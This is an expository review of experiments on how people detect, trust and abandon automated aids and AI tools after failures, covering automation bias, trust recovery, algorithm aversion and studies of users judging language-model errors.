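| What the aid did | Students | Students who misdiagnosed the critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Named the cause | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Named the cause and listed what to do | 14 | 7 (50%) |
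| Named the cause, listed what to do and did it once the student agreed | 14 | 5 (36%) |

The unaided group's results show that the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. Of the 42 aided students, 43 percent followed the wrong diagnosis, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be between about 30 and 60 percent.

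The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. Over the two hours, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 93 percent of the essential ones. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, this looks like a sensible way to save effort, not complacency. Yet 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

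Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Students who missed it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them were still checking as they had learned to but had stopped taking in what was on the screen, which they call "looking but not seeing".

The timing is only indirect evidence, because a student might have noticed the contradiction, quickly decided that the aid was right, and moved on. Manzey and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that their data were not fully conclusive, so in a second experiment they asked participants what they had seen. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. But incomplete checking is also a common cause of such mistakes. In two earlier experiments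 with a similar task, 21 percent of participants in one and 75 percent in the other followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully.

If people can look at information without taking it in, an organisation that counts human review as a safeguard may be overestimating its protection. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to draft discharge letters and requires a doctor to open the patient's record before signing each one. The software can log each time a doctor opens a record, and an auditor can use the log to confirm that a doctor reviewed every letter. In the life-support experiment, an auditor with such a log would have passed 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

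The log is worth keeping because it would still have exposed the other seven. Reading times might also help, but a doctor who spends the same forty seconds on every letter may be reading carelessly or may simply have letters that are all fine. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, the hospital needs some letters with known errors, such as errors inserted as a test.

The students still did better on average with the aid. When it was right, they got nearly every diagnosis right, compared with about 91 percent for the unaided group. Over the nineteen faults, that works out to roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it. If students always caught 57 percent of the aid's wrong diagnoses, it would have to be wrong about one time in five before it made them less accurate overall. This calculation treats all faults as equally serious, but in a space capsule one undiagnosed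 oxygen leak could easily outweigh the gain.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared this with wrong advice in another process-control simulation. Participants first completed several trials with a perfect aid. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group a wrong answer. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice, which slowed people down but made them only slightly less accurate.

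When advice is missing, as when a chatbot is offline or declines to answer, users can see the failure and know that they must do the work themselves. A chatbot that invents a court case instead gives its user what looks like finished work. A provider could therefore reduce the harm from errors by making its tool decline more often when it is likely to be wrong, though the tool would also give fewer useful answers. Wickens and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which aids indicate when they are less confident.

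Professional experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid indicated to pilots whether ice was forming on the wings or the tailplane. Compared with working unaided, pilots made considerably more correct decisions when the aid was right but did worse when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do about the ice.

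### Does more automation make failures worse?

The icing result fits a broader claim that automating more of a job improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. This is known as the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. One proposed reason is that operators lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

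In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the claim, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) More automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Manzey and colleagues report a consistent result from Mica Endsley and Kiris, who found that people made decisions more slowly when they went back to manual work after using a decision aid. The slowdown was greatest with a system much like the most automated aid in the life-support experiment.

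Few of the 18 studies involved professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted drop in performance when automation failed did not appear.

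Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most important was that the automation itself never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer helping the crew through the procedure kept working, and a better aid would naturally help people deal with a fault somewhere else. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and its eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. Its test of situation awareness asked crews which readings were important, but the crews needed to know what the readings were. Finally, the crews' own ratings of how much automation had put them out of touch did follow the lumberjack pattern.

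Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, causing confusion about which failures can fairly test such predictions.

The objection about the valve is a strong one for AI tools. In the nuclear study, the tool helped crews with an error that was not its own, as when a lawyer uses AI to look for flaws in an opponent's brief. The study did not test whether people notice the tool's own errors, such as an invented legal case.

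Still, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence from realistic work. Even the life-support experiment, which two defenders of the lumberjack effect helped to run, gives the effect only mixed support. Students with the most automated aid followed the wrong diagnosis slightly less often than the other aided groups, but they skipped more steps when a check was laborious. When they had to work by hand again, they controlled the capsule's oxygen slightly worse than at the start, while the other aided students had improved. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter, with 14 students in each group.

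It is therefore unclear whether someone who hands a whole task to an AI agent will miss more of its errors than someone who asks a chatbot for suggestions. Either way, the agent's user may have more to lose, because the agent can act on an error before anyone looks at it.

### From the control room to the chatbot

The students in the capsule had several advantages over a typical chatbot user. They had spent hours learning what each fault looked like, they had just heard an explicit warning, and with a few clicks they could bring up readings that settled the question. A chatbot user who wants to verify a claim may have to find a source, get access to it and read several pages. This suggests that users of AI tools might miss even more first failures than the students did.

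But the students were also busier. While they dealt with a fault, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually put it aside and reread it later. If competing tasks cause much of the problem, as the 1993 experiment suggests, an unhurried reader might do considerably better than the students, though a lawyer with a brief due at midnight might not.

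The user's prior knowledge also matters. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students could diagnose the critical fault, so the aided students probably knew enough to reject the wrong answer. An accountant who asks a chatbot about a familiar tax rule is in a similar position. But many people ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they could read a wrong one with full attention and still not notice the error.

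The students' aid also made its first error after only two hours, on the nineteenth diagnosis, whereas someone using a good chatbot might wait weeks for one. The visual-search results suggest that people would miss more errors after such a long wait, but none of these simulator studies followed operators through weeks of flawless work by an aid.

The exact percentages therefore do not carry over to chatbots. The attentional explanation is more likely to, because competing tasks and unnoticed contradictions affect both pilots and students. People can also miss an error while doing everything an observer would count as checking.

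The life-support experiment also stopped too early to show how a failure affects trust. Its students went straight back to manual work after the wrong diagnosis, so none had to decide whether to rely on the aid again.

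## Laboratory studies: what people do after a first failure

Someone who notices a first failure can carry on as before, check the tool more closely or stop using it. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray began to study that choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could use automatic controllers or run the process by hand. The researchers introduced faults and recorded how much the operators trusted and used the controllers.

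Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See's review of these experiments, the effect was largest immediately and then faded exponentially. If half the loss of trust disappeared within three trials, for example, a quarter would remain after six and an eighth after nine. This pattern applied to temporary faults. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until the operators understood it and learned to work around it.

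Trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable, possibly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see how well the automation would now have done. This resembles the hot stove effect in experiments with gambles.

The operators were most inclined to work by hand when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low. Lee's statistical model, which combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, so a loss of trust could lead to more checking as well as less use.

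### Less trust, better checking

A later experiment measured checking much more precisely. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 engineering students the life-support simulation described above, with an aid that diagnosed each fault and repaired it once the student agreed. The students had spent about four hours learning to handle faults without help and passed a test on another day. As before, they heard that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and they could check each diagnosis before confirming or rejecting it.

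There were four groups of 22 students. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Each group then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Early failure? | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

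The researchers tracked trust in the two groups that worked for the full two hours. Among students who had not seen an early failure, trust rose at first, then dropped sharply after the final failure to slightly below its starting level. Among students who had, the early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from that failure and never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

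Needing twenty successes to regain trust after one failure is close to the rational response under Bayes' rule. Someone who expects an aid to be right 95 percent of the time, and then sees it fail, needs 19 correct diagnoses to return to the same estimate (0.95 divided by 0.05), and someone who expects 99 percent needs 99. The students had just heard that the aid was highly reliable, so a slow recovery was reasonable. The comparison is only rough, because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability.

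The early failure also made the students check more thoroughly. Over the next 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen it opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not, so they skipped about a third as many. The difference lasted the whole two hours, even though their trust was recovering, and they did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis.

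When the aid failed at the end, 4.5 percent of the students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of the others. Lower trust went with better performance in this experiment, so a manufacturer that measured only trust would have concluded that the early failure was purely harmful.

The evidence for this is thin, because only 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis, nine who had not experienced an early failure and two who had. A split at least that uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time even if the early failure made no difference. How often people miss a first failure is also uncertain. Three of the 22 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure missed it. In the earlier life-support experiment, 5 of the 14 students with the same kind of aid missed it after 18 correct diagnoses.

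Manzey and colleagues reported these results again in 2012, as the second experiment in their paper. The 88 students, the test statistics and the 11 errors are the same, so the two publications count as one study.

The researchers also tested whether people can look at a contradiction without seeing it. They stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what they had found. Six of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what was on the screen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in memory. These results support "looking but not seeing", but students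 who had just accepted a diagnosis might instead have misremembered the readings to fit it.

Two features of the task probably helped students learn from the early failure. First, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so even students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis would soon find out. Users who accept an invented legal citation get no such warning. Second, the students knew which readings to open and could do so in seconds.

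The failure also came before they could form a habit of accepting the aid's answers. Students whose first failure came after 20 correct diagnoses had an experience closer to that of someone using a good AI tool, but their session ended with that failure. The experiment measured how far their trust fell but not whether they would have checked the aid's answers more the next day.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, did track people after a first failure that came later. Eighty online participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with help from an automated assistant, and learned the right answer each time. For one group, the assistant was perfect for the first 50 images, then became 10 percentage points less reliable with every 50 images until it was no better than chance. For the other group,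 the order was reversed, so the assistant started at chance and improved until it was perfect.

People who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout. The study detected no change in either group's trust as reliability rose or fell. Participants' accuracy dropped when the assistant got worse, which suggests they kept following it. The images were split 51 to 49, so participants had little chance of doing well on their own, and following the assistant may not have been complacency. As in the drone experiment, there may also be large differences between people that the averages don't show.

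### Giving up a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) contains the best-known evidence of excessive distrust. In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither.

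All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over the next ten rounds. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it.

Three more studies found the same effect when they compared people who had and had not seen the model perform. In two of them, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies in the paper, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it. Watching a human forecaster make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness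 to bet on the human.

The size of the effect varied a good deal. In the larger airline study, with 1,036 people, many participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63 percent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent, still a majority, did so if they had.

Seeing the model err made people's beliefs about its accuracy more realistic, even though it made their decisions about relying on it worse. In the first study, people with no experience of the model guessed that 47 percent of its forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had watched it guessed 28 percent, and the true figure was about 18 percent. In the larger airline study, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly. Those who had watched it expected 15, and it ranked 6 perfectly.

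Participants' choices depended on how their confidence in the model compared with their confidence in the human. They also overestimated themselves, and seeing errors lowered their confidence in themselves less than their confidence in the model. When they were equally confident in both, most chose the human. So a user's trust in an AI tool could fall to a sensible level, and the user could still make the mistake of going back to a worse alternative.

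The model missed the five-percentile target about four times in five, and its average error was 23 percentiles. Nobody could have checked a forecast before betting on it, because the model was predicting an uncertain future. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a tool that is visibly imperfect but better than they are, not to one that rarely fails.

The choice was also all or nothing, which matters because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Most AI tools allow this, since the user can edit a draft before sending it. Logg (2019) warns that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

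The claim that people judge machines more harshly than people also needs qualification. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) asked operators of a simulated plant to delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Lee and See report that trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined. But trust was more closely related to delegation when operators thought the controller was a machine. People may therefore be just as disappointed in a colleague who makes a mistake as in a machine, but more willing to keep giving the colleague work.

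### The belief that a machine either works or is broken

People differ in what they think one error means. Psychologists call the tendency to see automation as infallible the *perfect automation schema*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a questionnaire that measures two parts of this schema. The first is high expectations, with items such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The second is all-or-none beliefs, with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

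High expectations of a tool and all-or-none beliefs about it correlate only weakly. In the earlier research that Merritt and colleagues summarise, only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after an error. Someone can therefore expect a lot from a tool and still lose little trust when it makes a mistake.

All-or-none beliefs make sense for some machines. A working pocket calculator never gets 17 times 6 wrong, so one such error is strong evidence of a lasting defect, and the owner should throw the calculator away. A generative AI tool can make an occasional mistake while working as well as it ever does, so the same inference would lead its user to abandon a tool that has not changed. Providers therefore have a reason to tell new users that occasional errors are normal. But the questionnaire results are correlational and do not show that changing the belief would reduce the loss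 of trust.

### Which failures do the most damage

Lee and See's review suggests that a fault's predictability matters as much as its size. In some plant simulations, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to compensate for a constant error. Part of this evidence comes from Muir and Moray's 1996 pasteurisation experiment, which also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. That experiment may not be dependable, since FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to replicate it as failed.

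Errors on easy tasks may be especially harmful to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson state their finding in the title of a 2006 paper, *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*. One plausible reason is that people assume a machine that fails at something easy must be worse at anything hard. That inference is often wrong for generative AI, which can fail at simple copying and still produce a good argument. Users are also most likely to notice errors on easy tasks, so these errors may affect trust more than their number warrants.

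The order of failures may matter too. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm. The first puzzle went smoothly. In the second, fourth and sixth, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and changed little after the next two. The life-support students also reacted most strongly to the first failure.

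Participants considered the freeze less serious than the other two failures. Trust was lower after a serious failure than after a mild one, and it was also lower when the previous failure had been mild rather than serious. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure does extra damage when it follows a mild one, because the mild one has led people to expect nothing worse. Their data only partly support this, because the statistical test for an added effect of combining the two was not significant. Three failures in six puzzles is a high rate, so the robot's users had little time to forget the last one.

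A failure can also damage trust in other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than from one person's failure to another person. In the pasteurisation experiments, however, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

These findings may be compatible. The plant operators could watch the other controllers working normally, whereas people who only hear about a failure have no such evidence. The Texas lawyer who banned all AI from his office after one bad filing had never used it himself. A person who works with several AI tools every day might drop only the tool or feature that failed. But many AI products run on the same model, so some distrust of other products would be justified, and users often do not know which products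 share a model.

### Why some people check and others leave

These experiments offered people very different choices, which explains part of the disagreement between them.

| Study | Could people check an output? | Could they do without the tool? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Yes, by monitoring the controllers | Yes, by switching to manual control | Used distrusted controllers less and monitored them more |
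| Reichenbach and colleagues | Yes, with a few clicks | Not fully: the aid stayed on, but they could reject a diagnosis | Checked slightly more and caught more errors |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | No | Yes, by betting on a human | Became less likely to choose the model |
| Holland and Neyedli | Only by judging the image themselves | Yes, but with poor results | Apparently kept following the assistant |

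Neither experiment can show whether people would rather abandon an aid or check it after it fails, because the students in the capsule could not abandon theirs and the forecasters could not check theirs.

Another possible explanation is how much people need the tool. After a failure, people who can easily manage alone should abandon it, while those who need it should keep using it and check it. Some evidence fits this account. The people judging pixels had no good alternative and kept using the tool. In a study of car navigation that Lee and See describe, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could find their own way. The two algorithm studies also fit, since seeing the model perform affected choices much less in the larger airline study, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's, than in the admissions study, where they were only about a fifth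 larger.

But other results suggest that cost is not the whole explanation. In one version of the admissions experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, rather than between the model's and their own. The stranger's forecasts came from the first study's participants, so rejecting the model again cost about 40 cents on average. If only cost mattered, people should have chosen the model equally often in both versions, but they were more willing to choose it over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues rightly caution against comparing separate experiments, but the difference suggests that people are attached to their own judgement.

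*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports a similar result from the pasteurisation plant. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control, and some continued by hand until the process failed catastrophically. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort was not the obstacle.

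What people would actually lose without a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they will abandon it. The loss they expect seems to matter more, and it depends on how good they think they are at the task. In the navigation study, drivers in a familiar city were both more able and more confident, so the effects of ability and confidence cannot be separated. In another of the admissions studies, easier targets made people more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model did not change.

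After a first failure, users are most likely to start checking the tool's output usefully if they learn of the failure, know how to check and can do so with little effort. They are more likely to abandon the tool when they can't check its output and feel able to manage without it. An experienced accountant who finds a tax error in a chatbot's answer might go back to doing the work by hand, even if the chatbot makes fewer errors than she does. A newly hired bookkeeper might keep using the chatbot and either look up each rule or check nothing.

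To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the effort of checking independently of the effort of working alone, and let people choose freely whether to accept the tool's output, check it or stop using the tool. It would also need a tool that works for days before its first failure. The longest run without an error in these experiments was 50 images, and a busy chatbot user could get that many responses in an afternoon.

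## Experiments in which users see an AI tool fail

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports the experiment with an AI tool that comes closest to a single rare failure. Martell and colleagues showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general-knowledge questions. Only the third answer was wrong. Participants rated the reliability of each answer and their overall trust in the model as they went along.

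Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Ratings of individual answers recovered much faster than trust did, but participants expressed lasting distrust in their comments even though the later answers were accurate.

The gap between the two ratings may be reasonable, because a correct fourth answer deserves a high rating whatever happened on the third question, while a fair judgement of the model has to include the error. Someone who began with no idea of the model's error rate, like the wholesaler with her price quotes, should estimate it at 40 percent after the third question, 29 percent after the fifth, 17 percent after the tenth and 9 percent after the twentieth. Their confidence in the model would also recover quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone who started with high expectations would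 need longer to return to them, as in the life-support experiment, and the 17 correct answers after the error might not be enough.

Martell and colleagues warn that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust calibration and later use. Twenty trivia questions can't establish that, especially since a logarithmic curve is still rising at the last question. Participants had also seen only two correct answers before the error, so their experience was closer to a new user seeing an early error than to a regular user seeing a first error after months of good answers.

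The experiment also compared three ways of limiting the damage to trust. Some participants saw confidence scores, some read an explanation of what the system could do, and some could give feedback and had a degree of control. Trust recovered equally well in all three groups. But there was no comparison group without a strategy, so all three may have helped or none may have. With only about 23 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the strategies.

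### What people will pay for an imperfect tool

People risk nothing by rating a tool, so their ratings may reveal little about how much they rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance with money. Their 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected boxes. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a prompt that another person had supposedly written, guessed whether the tool would get it right, and then saw the result. Depending on their group, they saw one, three or five errors.

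Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid that price rather than their bid. People therefore do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed nine times in ten, that is 45 cents.

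| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Risk-neutral bid at the same success rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents | 18 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents | 11 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents | 4 cents |

Bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the success rate alone would justify. When errors rose from one to five, actual bids fell by 6 cents, while the risk-neutral bid fell by 20 cents. People who had seen the most reliable version of the tool undervalued it most.

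However, the risk-neutral figures assume that the tool would work as well for bidders as it had in the demonstration, even though bidders had to write their own prompts. A participant could believe that the tool handles nine good prompts out of ten and still doubt that their own would be good enough. If participants expected 60 percent of their prompts to be good enough, the right bid after one error would be 27 cents (0.9 × 0.6 × 50). But by the same reasoning, they should have bid 15 cents after five errors, and they bid 21. Doubts about prompting can therefore explain why the bids were low, but not why they were so similar after one error and after five.

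The similarity has other possible explanations. Participants may have blamed some of the errors on the other person's prompts and expected to do better themselves. They may also have found the bidding rule unfamiliar and settled for a number near the middle of the range. Finally, ten diagrams are only modest evidence about a tool, so a sensible person would not fully trust the observed success rate. But this narrows the gap only a little, since the risk-neutral bids with a uniform prior would be about 42, 33 and 25 cents.

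Everyone in this experiment saw at least one error, so it can't show how much damage a first failure does. But it suggests that people may not distinguish very sharply between good and bad tools. They valued a tool that failed half the time more than three quarters as much as one that failed a tenth of the time.

### One confident error or five?

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that varied the number of errors from none to nine. Participants played a betting game with a simulated AI system that answered 60 questions. For each question, they saw the system's answer with a confidence score, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the answer was right and won or lost the bet. The questions were fictional, so participants couldn't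 know the answers and had little but the confidence score to go on.

The system was right 70 percent of the time, and its right answers usually had higher scores than its wrong ones. After ten such questions, most groups saw one or more wrong answers with scores between 70 and 100 percent. For the rest of the game, right answers again usually had higher scores than wrong ones.

| Confident errors | Participants | Change in bets after the errors | Average bet over the last 20 questions |
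|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents |

Seeing five confident errors reduced users' bets by 1.4 cents, and the bets had not recovered by the end of the experiment. This drop is fairly good evidence of excessive caution. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen the errors judged 90 percent of the answers correctly, almost as many as the 92 percent in the group that had seen none. Because wins and losses were the same size, people this accurate would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents every time. Both groups bet too little, but the group that had seen the errors bet less.

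Dhuliawala and colleagues write in their summary that "even a few incorrect instances" with misleading confidence scores damage trust, "with very slow recovery". That describes the effect of five errors well, but not the effect of one, which reduced bets by 0.5 cents, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The data don't show that a single error is harmless either, since that group had only 27 people and the result is compatible with both no drop and a drop of more than a cent.

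The recovery was also slow only for a very short experiment. Sessions lasted 6.7 minutes on average, so the participants who never regained their confidence had only a few minutes to do so. When the five errors ended, they made up a third of everything the participants had seen, a far larger share than for someone who sees five bad answers in a year of using a chatbot.

The single confident error was the first with a misleading confidence score, but participants had already seen about three ordinary wrong answers in the first ten questions. Because participants could bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong, a lower bet meant less confidence in their own ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which is slightly different from less trust in the system. For someone deciding which outputs to check, that confidence may matter more than trust in the tool as a whole.

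Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite fault, in which the system gave five right answers with low confidence scores. Participants reduced their bets less than they did after confident errors, but the fault still cost them money. A provider that can't make its confidence scores accurate might therefore lose less trust by making them too low than too high, but users would then spend time checking correct answers.

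### How bad the error is and when it comes

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of a single error, whereas all the wrong answers in the betting game had much the same consequences. Their 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each saw an AI tool classify 14 images. In most groups the tool wrongly flagged one harmless image, which was the first, the last or a random one in between. The other participants saw no mistakes. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe.

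Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. Those who had just seen a severe mistake gave the lowest ratings, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for those who had just seen a mild one. The researchers found significant differences between individual groups only in the military setting, where a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

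This reaction may be sensible, because a severe false alarm is evidence that the tool can make severe mistakes. A count of errors alone doesn't show how severe they are. For example, an accountant might forgive a chatbot for ten clumsy sentences but not for one misplaced decimal point in a tax return.

The effect of timing is harder to interpret. Participants who saw the mistake on the last image gave their ratings immediately afterwards, while those who saw it on the first image did so after 13 more correct classifications. Late errors may damage trust more, or all errors may damage it equally and the effect may then fade. One participant who saw the early mistake described a change of mind "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to show those who saw the late mistake 13 more correct classifications and ask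 them again.

Freel and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, a robot's failure at the end of a task damaged trust the most, while in the other, severe errors at the beginning did. Their own finding that severity matters more at the end weakened and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded participants who had seen no mistakes. With 16 groups of about 23 people, their experiment was rather small for such a detailed comparison.

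Whichever explanation of the timing result is right, a company that surveys its users just after a serious failure will probably measure trust near its lowest point. If it waits until they have had another few dozen good answers, it may find much higher trust among the same people. Freel and colleagues also worry that designers could exploit this timing effect by ending each session with the tool's most reliable output, though they did not test this.

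### What one error implies about other tasks

In the betting game, seeing confident errors in one subject also made users trust the system less in another. In one version, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, in the other.

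The broadest evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), a study of 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

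For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that would change people's minds and trained a smaller language model to predict when this would happen. Across random pairs, the predicted chance that a person would revise the estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. The difference suggests that people treat a visible error as more informative than a visible success. The figures themselves are less reliable, because the training data contained an unusually large share of pairs that changed people's minds.

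This is reasonable if they already expect success, because a wrong answer from a tool that is usually right provides much more new information than a right one. But people also drew false conclusions from successes. Some saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues simulated cautious users, who give a model a question only when they are at least 99 percent sure it will answer well. With these users, GPT-4 scored slightly worse than smaller, weaker models, because its successes had made people too optimistic about how it would answer other questions. The models are now old and the differences were small, but the same overoptimism could affect users of much better tools. After a long run of successes, they may have no idea which tasks the tools still fail at.

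*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI (2023)* found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. This and the finding that most answers don't change people's expectations about other questions can both be true, because someone can believe that a good chatbot is good at everything and keep that belief after it makes one mistake about a television series.

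### Easy tasks and strange answers

Some errors affect people's expectations more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, which answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for people. But it was about as likely to fail on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

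Participants wrongly expected ChatGPT to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and 65 percent of the hardest. When they learned that it had failed one of the easiest problems, they lowered their expectations for another problem by about five percentage points more than when it had failed one of the hardest. That inference would be sound for a human student but was mistaken for ChatGPT.

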